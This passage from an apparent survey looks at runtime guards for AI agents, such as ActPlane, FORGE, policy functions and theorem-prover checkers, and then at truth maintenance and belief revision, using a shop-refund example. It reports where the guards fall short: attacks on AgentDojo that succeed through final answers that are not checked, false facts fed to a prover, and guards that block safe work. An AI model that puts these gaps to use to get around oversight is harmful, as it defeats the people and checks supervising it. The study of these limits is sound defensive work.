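Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded pieces of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. With ActPlane, the agent ended up complying in 86 of the 114 cases, compared with 38 to 44 under three guards that check tool calls. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 cases that broke no rule, almost always because a model had translated the written norm into a rule that was too broad.

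The explanation that accompanies a block strongly affected whether the agent complied. When the same engine gave only a bare error message, it detected about as many violations, but the agent complied in only 31% of the detected cases, compared with 98% when the engine gave an explanation.

The score for doing what the user had asked rose by 9.9 points on 21 complete coding tasks, which were chosen because ActPlane could enforce some of their requirements. Replaying an agent's work took 1.9% longer with 32 rules loaded. The highest overhead in the tests was 8.4%, with 100 rules and a much heavier workload.

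### Policies on whole paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, offer a general definition that covers all these designs. A policy is a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P the path of steps it has taken so far, s\* the act it proposes and Σ a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the act would violate the policy. One of their examples requires approval before external actions. For a high-risk agent, it returns 1 if s\* is an external action and P contains no human approval, and 0 otherwise. The shop's version would have to look for approval of the particular claim, or one approval could cover every later payment on the same path.

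Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of act. It can forbid the refund agent from making payments, but it cannot make a payment depend on an earlier approval. An instruction in a prompt is not a policy under this definition, because it makes some paths less likely without evaluating any of them.

Kaptein and colleagues require the policy π to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result. Otherwise the guard could allow a payment on one run and block an identical one on the next. Determinism also lets an auditor recompute a decision from the path, the proposed act, the shared record and the version of the policy. It does not ensure that the decision is right, since a badly written policy can give the same wrong result every time.

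Some designers prefer to have a second language model judge the agent's acts. The definition allows this if the second model's verdict is recorded as a step in P for the policy to read. The guard's decision can then be reproduced from the record, even though the model might give a different verdict if run again.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues compute

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

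and let the organisation decide at what value of v to pause or block the act. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a v of 0.65, so many faint suspicions can add up to a block. The formula gives the true probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, which is doubtful when several policies react to the same feature of an act. The numbers themselves are also uncertain. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that sells an implementation, and its scores so far indicate severity and are not measured probabilities. The paper reports no experiments, so the effect on violations, task success and delay is unknown.

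### Policy languages and hooks in products

Organisations already use policy languages to control access to their software. Palumbo and colleagues name Amazon's Cedar, whose evaluation algorithm is formally verified, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. In Cedar, F1 might read:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 && !context.approved };
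```

The program that requests a decision must supply `context.approved`. The engine does not look up the approval, so its decision is only as reliable as that value. Palumbo and colleagues observe that such systems mostly decide based on identity, group membership and resource attributes, and keep little or no history. A designer can still use them for F1 by storing the history elsewhere and passing the result to the engine.

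Coding agents let users attach checks at certain points. Zheng and colleagues cite the hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code and the approval policies in OpenAI's Codex as examples of fixed patterns that a program compares with each tool call. Their own guard of this kind corrected 38 of the 114 violations and intervened wrongly in 28 of the 76 compliant cases. Fixed patterns suit norms about a single recognisable command better than norms about order, such as testing before committing.

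Designers can also add richer guards to existing products. Palumbo and colleagues attached FORGE to the Copilot Chat agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. It prevents the agent from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit. Kyvvu's engine works with LangChain and with agents built in Microsoft Copilot Studio.

### Letting a symbolic engine decide

With a guard, the model still chooses the act and the rules can only veto or redirect it. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, take the decision away from the model. They work at the company Otera, and their test case is insurance claims, which resemble the refund case:

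1. A large model translates the terms and conditions into first-order logic. This happens once per document, and an expert can then correct the result.
2. For each claim, a smaller model identifies the people and things involved and lists which of the defined conditions hold.
3. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, decides whether the claim is covered.

The shop's rule for payments could be

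∀c: (damaged(c) ∧ within_limit(c)) ∨ (damaged(c) ∧ approved(c)) → payable(c)

which allows a payment for any damaged item if the amount is within the limit or the manager has approved it. To decide on c17, the prover assumes ¬payable(c17) and looks for a contradiction. On Friday the only relevant fact is damaged(c17). There is no contradiction, so the agent may not pay. Once the manager's approval adds approved(c17), the assumption contradicts the rule, which proves that the claim is payable. The prover also returns the rule and the two facts it needed, so an auditor gets a reason that actually produced the decision. The shop could have a person review any claim whose proof uses a particular condition.

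The prover treats anything it cannot prove as not covered, so a fact that the model overlooks usually leads to a refusal, which harms the customer more than the shop.

Peer and Stabinger tested ATA on 600 claims in three kinds of insurance, with policy documents of 20 to 50 pages. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the document and decided by itself:

| System | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
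|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 65.9% | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| ATA without human corrections | 72.9% | 74.0% | 88.6% |

The comparison slightly favors ATA, because the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ATA's rules. When Gemini 2.5 Pro decided the travel claims alone, it got 76.5% right, more than uncorrected ATA. The large gain came from human correction, which raised ATA's accuracy to 87.2%. Peer and Stabinger compared each travel rule with the original text, without looking at the test claims, then added missing clauses and conditions and clarified vague ones. Because they made the corrections themselves and the data are private, it is unclear whether an insurer's staff would do as well. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably narrow the gap.

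ATA gave the same answers every time the researchers repeated a test, while the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning varied slightly on all three datasets. Repeatability makes it easier to see the effect of changing a rule. But even the corrected system got about one travel claim in eight wrong, and it would make the same errors on every run.

This division of labour suits decisions that follow from written conditions. It would be little help in composing a tactful reply to an angry customer, and Peer and Stabinger accept that it does not fit every task.

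### What limits a guard

Palumbo and colleagues can prove that a forbidden act never takes place under FORGE, provided that every relevant act passes through the guard and the guard receives accurate facts. In the AgentDojo test, FORGE did not check the agent's final written answers. Once the researchers discounted attempts that FORGE had blocked, the few remaining successful attacks were in those answers. If a shop guards only its payment function, its agent can still promise a customer money in an email.

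Some norms are too vague to test. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 norms in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as explaining a change before making it, which an operating system cannot observe. Most of the others also needed interpretation. For example, "run the full test suite" does not name a command. FORGE rules can use a language model to check whether a text meets a criterion. A shop could use this to enforce a norm that refusals must be polite, but the guard would make the same sort of mistakes as the agent.

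A guard can also achieve compliance by blocking useful work. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an engine that blocks every task prevents all violations but is useless. They therefore propose completing as much valuable work as possible while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit. In a test on 361 office and personal tasks, ActPlane prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes but also fired on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only logs what it would have done, then enforcing it once the log looks reasonable.

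The two refund norms conflict when the guard itself fails. Kaptein and colleagues advise blocking everything until the guard works again, at least where regulators require guarantees. This prevents violations of F1, but if the block also covers refusals, the customer gets no answer, which may violate O1.

Wrong facts are harder to deal with, because the guard then works as designed. Peer and Stabinger describe ATA as immune to malicious instructions, since a claimant's text cannot change the rules or the proof procedure. They concede that the text could still alter the facts that reach the prover, and one false fact is enough to cause a wrong payment. Ordinary mistakes have the same effect. If the refund agent stored damaged(c17) based on the photo alone, and nobody removes that entry when the photo turns out to be reused, every guard described here will allow the payment once the manager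 approves it.

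## Recording the reasons for beliefs: Doyle's truth maintenance system

A belief stored only as damaged(c17) has no link to the photo that supports it. A truth maintenance system (TMS) records that link, so it can withdraw the belief if the photo is discredited.

Jon Doyle described his system in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT and in a 1979 article, *A Truth Maintenance System*. He took rational thought to be the process of finding reasons for attitudes, and he counted desires and intentions among the attitudes, as well as beliefs. On this view, the agent's intention to pay claim c17 needs a reason just as much as its belief that the item is damaged. A program can store the intention as one more statement, with "a refund is due" among its reasons. If the refund stops being due on Saturday, the intention loses its support, whereas the plain AgentSpeak agent would still pay on Monday. (The interpreter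 would have to check the intention's support before each step, since a TMS does not stop an act by itself.)

Twelve years later, McAllester (1990) judged in *Truth Maintenance* that Doyle's seminal idea was the separate module for maintaining beliefs, more than any particular mechanism inside it. The TMS represents every statement it receives from the reasoner as a node and does not interpret its content, so it would treat "Photo genuine" the same way if the statement were labelled N17.

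### Nodes and justifications

Doyle's basic kind of reason is the support-list justification. It has two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list, and it is valid when everything in the in-list is in and everything in the out-list is out. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, writes it as ⟨I | O → c⟩, where I is the in-list, O the out-list and c the conclusion. The refund claim needs three of these at first (a dash marks an empty list):

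```
J1:  ⟨ –             | photo reused  →  photo genuine ⟩
J2:  ⟨ photo genuine | –             →  damaged ⟩
J3:  ⟨ damaged       | –             →  refund due ⟩
```

J1 lets the agent believe that the photo is genuine unless it has a reason to believe otherwise. Doyle calls the node for this belief an assumption because the justification currently supporting it has something in its out-list. A justification with both lists empty is always valid, and its conclusion is a premise.

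A node that is "in" must also have well-founded support, which is a chain of valid justifications that starts from premises and assumptions and never uses a belief to support itself. Reading the chain backwards explains the belief. For example, the refund is due because the item is damaged, the item counts as damaged because the photo is genuine, and the photo counts as genuine because nothing indicates reuse.

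"Out" is weaker than "false". A statement and its negation are separate nodes, so four combinations are possible, as Forbus and de Kleer (1993) explain in *Building Problem Solvers*. If "damaged" is in and "not damaged" is out, the agent takes the item to be damaged. If the labels are reversed, it takes the item to be intact. If both are out, the agent has no view. If both are in, the agent's information conflicts, but the TMS reports the conflict only if the reasoner has declared that the two nodes together form a contradiction.

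### Updating the labels

Doyle described his procedure informally. Beck's version spells out what happens when the reasoner adds a justification:

1. The TMS stores the justification. If the conclusion is already in, it stops there.
2. If the justification is not valid, the TMS notes a node that blocks it and stops.
3. Otherwise, it collects the conclusion and every node whose label depends on it, directly or through other nodes, and sets them all to "unknown".
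4. It labels whatever the known nodes settle. A node comes in if one of its justifications is valid, and goes out if all of them are invalid. Each new label may settle others.
5. For any nodes still unknown, it makes a choice, provisionally treating unknown nodes as out. If a later label undermines a choice, it resets the nodes involved and tries again.

Suppose the shop discovers the reuse on Saturday, and a clerk enters the courier's report only on Sunday morning. The report is a premise, and it brings a fourth justification:

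```
J4:  ⟨ courier reported damage | –  →  damaged ⟩
```

| Node | Friday: photo arrives | Saturday: reuse found | Sunday: report entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo reused | out | in | in |
| Photo genuine | in | out | out |
| Courier reported damage | out | out | in |
| Damaged | in, by J2 | out | in, by J4 |
| Refund due | in, by J3 | out | in, by J3 |

On Saturday, the new premise "photo reused" invalidates J1, so the TMS withdraws "photo genuine" and the other two beliefs, which depend on it. Nobody has to write a rule for cancelling refunds. On Sunday, J4 restores "damaged", and J3, which the TMS has kept, restores "refund due" without any new reasoning. However, if the agent sent the customer a refusal on Saturday night, changing the label will not recall it.

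Setting the affected nodes to "unknown" first prevents circular support. For example, the agent's belief in the damage might put the item on a list of damaged stock, and another rule might infer damage from the list. When the photo fails, a simpler program might look for another valid justification for "damaged", find the list entry, and keep the belief, although the entry exists only because of that belief. Forbus and de Kleer warn against this shortcut. Their procedure first labels everything that rested on the withdrawn assumption "out", and only then looks for other support. Neither the damage nor the list entry has any, so both stay "out".

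A belief may have several valid justifications, but the TMS marks only one as its current support. If the clerk had entered the courier's report on Friday, after the photo, "damaged" would already have been in, and the TMS would have kept J2 as its support. An auditor who read only that link would conclude that the shop relied entirely on the photo. The network would also contain the justification based on the courier's report, so the auditor needs to look at all the belief's justifications.

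### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

The labels can also be consistent with every justification and still include a contradiction. Suppose the photo carries Tuesday's date, while the courier's log records delivery on Wednesday. The agent assumes that the photo is genuine unless "photo reused" is in, and that the log is right unless "log wrong" is in. Together these assumptions imply that the customer photographed the broken item at home before it arrived. Doyle's remedy is dependency-directed backtracking:

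1. The TMS follows the supporting justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions beneath it, here "photo genuine" and "log right".
2. It records the conflict as a new node, which states that these assumptions cannot all hold.
3. It picks one assumption to give up, say "log right", and finds a node in the out-list of its justification, here "log wrong".
4. It gives "log wrong" a justification, whose in-list contains the recorded conflict and "photo genuine".

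"Log wrong" is now in, so "log right" goes out and the contradiction disappears. The retraction has a stated reason, so it can be undone. When the shop discovers the reuse on Saturday, "photo genuine" goes out, "log wrong" loses its support, and the agent trusts the log again.

The recorded reason explains why one of the two assumptions had to be retracted, but not why the TMS rejected the log and kept the photo, which turned out to be the wrong choice. Forbus and de Kleer leave the choice to the reasoner, and in their demonstration program the user chooses which assumption to retract. One retraction may not be enough, since the contradiction may also have support that rests on other assumptions.

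This machinery was originally meant to save time in searches. In an example from Forbus and de Kleer, a designer has to choose A or B, then C or D, then E or F. A is incompatible with C, and B with E. Chronological backtracking always reverses the latest choice, so after A, C and E fail together, it tries A, C and F, which must fail for the same reason. It tries all eight combinations. A program that records each conflict with its causes can skip two of them, A, C, F and B, D, E. If D and F together require a long calculation, chronological backtracking also repeats it after switching from A to B, whereas a TMS keeps the result and a record that it depends only on D and F.

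### Networks with no consistent labelling, or with two

Out-lists make some networks impossible to label. Suppose the shop's agent commits itself to a refund unless the budget is exceeded, and committing to this refund would exceed the budget:

```
⟨ –                | budget exceeded  →  refund committed ⟩
⟨ refund committed | –                →  budget exceeded ⟩
```

If "budget exceeded" is out, the refund is committed, which brings "budget exceeded" in. The commitment then has no valid reason, and without it the budget is not exceeded. Any loop with an odd number of out-list links can cause this problem. Beck shows that on this pattern, Doyle's procedure can reset the same two nodes forever. On the shortest such loop, where a belief's only reason is that the belief is out, the procedure stops, but it labels the belief in and records it as its own support. This failure is harder to catch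 because the result looks like any other set of labels.

An even number of out-list links can instead allow two labellings. If the agent should pay unless it refuses, and refuse unless it pays, either answer is consistent. The TMS holds only one set of beliefs at a time, and here the order of entry decides which. If the reasoner enters the justification for paying first, "pay" comes in and blocks "refuse". In the opposite order, the customer gets a refusal. To compare the two outcomes, the program has to relabel the network, which Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* notes can take considerable work. (A later design avoids this by labelling each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it.)

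Beck also found that the procedure can loop endlessly, even when the network has a consistent labelling, if it keeps revisiting the nodes in an unlucky order. Shuffling the order fixes this in practice. But if a network has several consistent labellings, a random order could make a run hard to reproduce for an audit.

### The partial match with answer set programming

Answer set programming, which Tummala and Inclezan used to build plans with penalties, offers a more exact account of what Doyle's procedure is trying to compute. Each justification becomes a rule, with the in-list as ordinary conditions and the out-list as conditions that begin with "not":

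```
genuine  ←  not reused
damaged  ←  genuine
due      ←  damaged
```

An answer set is a set of conclusions that includes the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold, and in which every member has non-circular support. The three rules above have one answer set, {genuine, damaged, due}, which matches the nodes that are in on Friday. Beck credits Charles Elkan with proving this correspondence and with showing that deciding whether a network has an acceptable labelling is NP-complete. No known method decides this quickly for every network. The problem is just as hard in the worst case when a single justification is added to a network that already has a correct labelling.

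The match fails on the odd loops. The budget example has no answer set, and a solver would report that, whereas Doyle's procedure keeps running or returns a faulty labelling. Contradictions also break the match. In answer set programming, a designer can forbid "photo genuine" and "log right" from holding together. With only the original rules for the photo and the log, a solver would then find no answer set, because no rule lets it conclude that the log is wrong. Doyle's TMS resolves the contradiction by adding a justification for "log wrong" that nobody supplied. This keeps the agent running, but the original reasons may no longer support its beliefs. Beck therefore leaves this backtracking out of the formal version.

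The procedure is still useful within these limits. Ticker, a program that reasons about streams of incoming data, uses it to update an answer set step by step as rules are added and removed. Beck had to add a way to remove rules, since Doyle provided none.

### Simpler systems, and what support leaves out

Much of the trouble comes from the out-lists, and many later systems dropped them. Forbus and de Kleer call the versions that have them "surprisingly hard to use", and McAllester reported in 1990 that most practical applications did not use them. Without out-lists, the TMS can label nodes by simple forward propagation, and "photo genuine" is an assumption that the reasoner switches on and later switches off. However, J1 disappears from the network. An auditor can see in the record that the agent stopped assuming the photo was genuine, but the link to the reuse exists only in the reasoner.

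With or without out-lists, a TMS checks whether beliefs are supported, not whether they are true. If the courier confused two parcels, "damaged" stays in because its justification is still valid. The TMS also depends on the reasoner to report the right kind of reason. If the reasoner had entered "photo genuine" as a premise, then "photo genuine", "damaged" and "refund due" would all have stayed in even after the photo was found to be reused.

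The labels also have no history. On Sunday, they don't show that "refund due" was out the day before, so the shop has to log each change with its time. The justifications stay in the network even when they are no longer valid. That helps an auditor, but Forbus and de Kleer point out that it fills the memory of a program whose facts change often. They also advise against using a TMS where working out a conclusion again takes less work than looking it up.

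### A lighter version for BDI agents

BDI agents often repeat computationally heavy work because they test the context conditions of their plans again and again. In *Multi-Cycle Query Caching in Agent Programming*, Behrens, Dastani and colleagues store the answers to these queries. The simplest method empties the store in every cycle. A second method keeps each answer with the facts it depends on, and deletes the answer only when one of those facts changes. In *Truth maintenance in knowledge-based systems*, Nguyen (2014) describes this as a "light-weight" TMS.

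The light TMS beats emptying the store when

p × K × c_query > U × c_check + (1 − p) × K × c_delete

Here K is the number of different queries in a cycle, p is the share of queries that recur in the next cycle with their answers still valid, and U is the number of updates. The left side is the computation saved by not repeating queries. The right side is the computation needed to check which answers each update affects and delete them. Keeping answers is therefore worthwhile when queries take a lot of computation and the agent's beliefs change slowly.

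Behrens and colleagues tested both methods on existing programs for two BDI platforms, GOAL and 2APL. The table gives the average cost of a query, in multiples of the lowest average on the same platform:

| Program | Platform | No stored answers | Emptied every cycle | Light TMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts, 10 passengers | GOAL | 6.67 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Stacking 100 blocks | GOAL | 12.92 | 11.51 | 10.53 |
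| Searching a small cave | 2APL | 34.64 | 35.99 | 14.13 |
| Searching a large cave | 2APL | 82.41 | 52.56 | 41.62 |
| Clearing 10 bombs | 2APL | 3.61 | 2.82 | 2.93 |

In the small cave, the light TMS raised the share of queries with a stored answer from 54% to 80% and cut the average query time by more than half. With the bombs, the share and the average time hardly changed. On GOAL, recording the facts behind an answer made each fresh query take 1.5 to 2 times as long, but the agent needed far fewer fresh queries, so the average still fell. In Jason, the researchers tried only the version that empties the store, and the largest reduction in query time was about 17%. All these figures are for queries alone, so an agent's total running time would fall by a smaller percentage.

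The system is lightweight because it stores no intermediate results. Suppose the refund agent has stored the answer that a refund is due on c17, along with the database entry for the photo that supports it. If a clerk deletes that entry, the system also deletes the stored answer. The next query starts afresh and may find the courier's report instead. An auditor can look up the facts behind an answer, but must rerun the query to see the steps that led from those facts to the answer.

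## Tracking every set of assumptions: the assumption-based system and belief revision

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time, so when the photo and the courier's log conflict, it has to reject one of them before the agent can continue. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, objected that a contradiction between two beliefs rules out only the conclusions that rest on both, and that a program can still usefully draw conclusions from each one separately. His own programs for analysing electronic circuits often needed to compare incompatible explanations. His assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS) therefore records, for every belief, all the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

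### Environments, labels and nogoods

Four assumptions matter for claim c17:

- A: the photo is genuine.
- B: the courier's report is accurate.
- W: the customer bought the item within the refund period.
- M: the match with an older claim is correct.

An environment is any set of assumptions. A belief holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. Here A and B each justify "damaged", and "damaged" together with W justifies "refund due". A belief's label lists the smallest environments in which it holds, so the label of "refund due" contains {A,W} and {B,W}. If the match is correct, the photo cannot be genuine, so the ATMS stores {A,M} as a nogood, a set known to be contradictory.

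De Kleer requires four properties of a label:

- **Consistent:** no environment in the label contains a nogood.
- **Sound:** the belief follows from every environment in the label.
- **Complete:** every consistent environment that supports the belief contains one from the label.
- **Minimal:** no environment in the label contains another.

With such a label, the program can tell whether a belief holds under given assumptions without any further reasoning. It checks that the assumptions contain no nogood and then looks for an environment from the label among them:

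| Assumptions adopted | Contains a nogood? | Is the refund due? |
|---|---|---|
| A, W | no | yes, from {A,W} |
| W, M | no | no |
| A, W, M | yes, {A,M} | no answer, because the set is contradictory |
| B, W, M | no | yes, from {B,W} |

Once the shop adopts M, it has to leave out A. Only {B,W} can then support the refund, which is still due. The environment {A,W} stays in the label because it is not contradictory by itself, and it would support the refund again if the match turned out to be a mistake. Switching between these views requires no relabelling. (De Kleer calls a belief "in" if it holds in at least one consistent environment, so "pay" and "refuse" can both be in.)

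### Computing a label

Suppose the shop adds a rule that if a refund is due and the match is correct, the agent should pay but warn the customer about the reused photo. The ATMS computes the label of "pay with warning" as follows:

1. It takes one environment from the label of each belief that the rule requires and merges them, and does this for every possible choice. "Refund due" supplies {A,W} and {B,W}, and M supplies {M}, so the results are {A,W,M} and {B,W,M}.
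2. It drops every result that contains a nogood. {A,W,M} contains {A,M}, so only {B,W,M} is left.
3. It adds what is left to the belief's existing label and drops any environment that contains another.
4. If the label has changed, it repeats the process for every belief that depends on this one.

Step 3 drops nothing in this example. But if someone added a rule that the photo and the courier's report together prove the damage, step 1 would produce {A,B} for "damaged", and step 3 would drop it because {A} is enough. When a justification leads to a contradiction, the ATMS stores the resulting environments as nogoods and removes from every label any environment that contains a nogood.

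Circular support causes no trouble, because an environment propagated around a loop of justifications ends up unchanged or larger, and step 3 discards it. The labels also do not depend on the order in which the reasoner enters its justifications, so an ATMS run is easier to reproduce in an audit than a run of Doyle's system.

Withdrawing a justification is much harder than adding one. If the justification led to a nogood, the ATMS has to restore every environment that the nogood excluded, possibly in every label. De Kleer therefore recommends giving any justification that may need withdrawing an extra assumption, which the reasoner can later declare contradictory. A shop could use an assumption such as "the May refund policy applies". The label of each refund would then show which version of the policy it depended on.

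### The cost of keeping every option open

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, so 10 assumptions allow 1,024. A single label can hold up to 252 of them, the number of ways to choose five assumptions from ten. With 20 assumptions, the maximum label size is 184,756. De Kleer still considered the ATMS practical with 1,000 assumptions, because real problems rarely come near these limits and small nogoods rule out many environments. The nogood {A,M}, for example, rules out a quarter of them. He also acknowledged that the ATMS suits tasks that need all or most of the solutions, and that a program that needs only one has to do extra work to control it.

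Furuya and Miyano (1992), in *NP-complete Problems on Label Updating Calculation in ATMS*, proved that even one update can be hard. One of their two problems is to decide whether a new justification produces any consistent environment at all. They show that a program that could always do this quickly could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The translation works like this:

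- Each variable becomes two assumptions, "x is true" and "x is false", which together form a nogood.
- Each clause becomes a belief whose label lists the three ways to satisfy it.
- The new justification requires all the clauses at once.

A consistent environment then exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together. Furuya and Miyano's other problem is to decide whether a new justification produces an environment that contains none of those already in the label. This problem is NP-complete even without nogoods. They conclude that general real-time use seems to require some restrictions.

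One response is to compress the labels. *CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) lets the program treat an intermediate conclusion as an assumption. If D stands for "the item is damaged", an ordinary ATMS gives "refund due" the environments {D,W}, {A,W} and {B,W}. CATMS stores only {D,W}, because A and B each imply D. To check whether the refund is due under B and W, it adds everything they imply, obtains {B,D,W}, and finds {D,W} inside it. This moves some of the work from updates to queries. DeCoste and Collins report significant savings on a program that reasons about physical systems. But an auditor would no longer see the photo or the courier's report in the label and would have to work back from D to find them.

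He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, set fixed limits instead. Their checker reviews actions that language model agents propose for cloud infrastructure, such as switching a database to a backup server. It allows at most 64 observations, six observations per derivation and 64 environments per label. With so few observations, it can store each environment as a single 64-bit number and test almost instantly whether one environment contains another. If it reaches a limit, it errs towards blocking the action.

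In tests with 80 or more background rules and derivations two to four steps long, the checker's own search hit these limits and approved none of eight cases. When an outside proposer, a role intended for a language model, submitted only the relevant derivations, the checker verified them in less than 0.3 milliseconds. Finding a derivation is much harder than checking one, but a model can do the search without being trusted because the checker verifies what it submits.

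### Diagnosing faults

In fault diagnosis, each assumption is that one component works. Suppose two lamps share a battery, and the wiring is known to be sound. If the first lamp stays dark, the battery and the first bulb cannot both be working, so {battery, bulb 1} is a nogood. If the second lamp also stays dark, {battery, bulb 2} is also a nogood. Any explanation must include a faulty component from each nogood, so the smallest explanations are a dead battery or two broken bulbs. According to de Kleer, the best next measurement is the one that gives the most information about the assumptions still in doubt, which here means testing the battery.

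De Kleer's earlier program LOCAL diagnosed electronic circuits by looking for contradictions of this kind. GDE, a later diagnostic system, was built on the ATMS. Almeida and Casals (2026) describe it in *From Doyle to AGM* as one of the few belief-maintenance programs of the period that went beyond small demonstrations.

He and Yu apply the same idea to a database whose main server has stopped responding. If the server has crashed, a backup should take over. But if the server still works and a network fault has made it unreachable, promoting the backup would leave two servers accepting conflicting changes. The checker permits an action only if it is safe under every explanation that it has not ruled out. Otherwise it orders a test that changes nothing, or calls in a person.

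The checker also requires independent evidence that the action is needed. It counts only derivations that share no observation and no source that could fail as a unit. The two environments in the refund claim's label would not count as independent, because both include W and a single wrong purchase date would defeat both.

He and Yu report no unsafe approvals in their tests when the design's assumptions held. They labelled the test cases themselves. In an early pilot with 40 cases, strict checking blocked every unsafe action but also all 19 needed repairs. They therefore added structured proof forms, feedback on rejected proofs and diagnostic tests.

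### Truth maintenance across several agents

The courier may run its own agent with its own ATMS. If that agent reports only the conclusion "damaged", the shop's agent has to store it as an unexplained fact. If it also sends the label, the shop's agent can merge the environments with its own, provided both agents use the same name for the same assumption. They also have to exchange nogoods. If the courier discovers that its driver confused two parcels, the shop's agent will still treat the refund as supported by {B,W} until it receives this information.

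Almeida and Casals list simultaneous updates, differences in the reliability of sources and strict time limits among the difficulties of revising beliefs in distributed systems. They think the ATMS could suit parallel processing but know of no well-documented parallel version. Furuya and Miyano cite two parallel versions, from 1989 and 1990. Both ran on a single machine whose processors shared a memory, which is easier than having separate agents exchange messages. He and Yu avoid much of the problem by letting several models propose derivations while one checker maintains all the labels. The shop and the courier could share a checker in this way only if both trusted whoever ran it.

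In 1990, Doyle and Michael Wellman described a less strict distributed service that uses recorded reasons to revise beliefs only when this seems convenient. That saves work, but an agent may act on a belief that has already lost its support.

### Belief revision without recorded reasons

A nogood, like Doyle's record of a conflict, does not determine which assumption to give up. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) describes SNeBR, an assumption-based system that lets the user choose. AGM, a separate line of research named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, addresses the choice by stating conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. Shapiro found it "most amazing" that the two traditions almost never cited each other.

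AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from it. Expansion, K + p, adds the statement p and its consequences, even if the result is contradictory. Contraction, K − p, removes p. Revision, K * p, adds p and keeps the beliefs consistent. It can be defined from the other two:

K * p = (K − ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up the belief that p is false, along with enough other beliefs that this no longer follows, and then adds p. There are six basic postulates for revision, where Cn(K) means everything that follows from K:

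| Postulate | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing that does not follow from p and its old beliefs. |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | New information does not leave the agent with a contradiction. |
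| Vacuity | if ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K * p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent loses no beliefs. |
| Extensionality | if p ≡ q, then K * p = K * q | Equivalent statements have the same effect. |

Two more postulates cover revision by "p and q". The Success postulate would be a poor rule for a claims department, because the department would have to believe every customer. Almeida and Casals describe later versions of the theory that let an agent reject doubtful information.

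They also report many counterexamples to Recovery, a postulate for contraction. Recovery requires that if an agent gives up a belief and then adds it back, all its original beliefs return. Suppose the refund agent believes that the screen is cracked and therefore that the item is damaged. It gives up both beliefs, and then the courier reports unspecified damage. Under Recovery, the agent must again believe that the screen is cracked, although it has no new reason to.

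The postulates still allow many results. To choose among them, Gärdenfors ranks beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is how reluctant the agent should be to give each one up. When the agent has to give up one of two beliefs, it keeps the more entrenched one.

### Foundations against coherence

The two traditions reflect different views of what justifies a belief. On the foundations view, which a TMS follows, an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence view, the agent may keep a belief as long as it fits with the others, wherever it came from, and should change its beliefs as little as possible.

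The difference matters if the courier never filed a report. When the shop finds the older claim, M contradicts "photo genuine" but does not contradict "damaged". A TMS withdraws "damaged" and "refund due" because they have lost their only support. An agent that just minimised change could keep both and pay the customer. Gärdenfors can avoid this result with a suitable entrenchment ranking. When the agent gives up "photo genuine", it also gives up "damaged" if it is more attached to "the item is undamaged unless the photo is genuine" than to "the photo is genuine or the item is damaged". The ranking then has the same effect here as a recorded reason, but few shop managers could check it.

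Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, defended recording the reasons for beliefs against four criticisms from Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman. The first, a psychological one, was that people seldom remember why they believe something and often keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Doyle replied that a program need not imitate this, and that people might prefer a system that reasons better than they do.

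Harman also objected that the foundations view is not conservative, because it abandons beliefs that nothing has called into question. Doyle answered that a designer who wants beliefs to persist can give each one the default reason that nobody has directly challenged it. His own TMS was already designed to change no more than necessary when it updated its labels.

Gärdenfors's main practical objection was that keeping track of reasons takes far more resources than it is worth. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not analysed the resources required. If no justification has an out-list, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With out-lists, it can grow exponentially, but so can the time for revision with a fixed entrenchment ranking. The ranking may also have to change as the agent learns, and nobody had specified how. Doyle could give no exact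 figure for the work this would add, but he argued that if a ranking captures all the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date should take about as much work as maintaining the reasons.

The last criticism was that recorded reasons are unnecessary, because a program could recover them from the entrenchment ranking. The best available definition counted one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first always meant giving up the second. Doyle showed that this fails when a belief has two independent reasons. With both the photo and the courier's report on file, the agent can give up either one and still believe the damage occurred, so by this definition neither is a reason for that belief. An auditor who asked why the shop had paid would get no answer, even though either piece of evidence was enough to justify the payment.

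Doyle was defending his own invention, and he left open whether either theory could fully reproduce the other. His case is strongest for systems that people have to maintain and inspect. A new inference already has the form of a reason, so the program can store it directly, whereas a ranking has to order every belief relative to all the others.

### Using both

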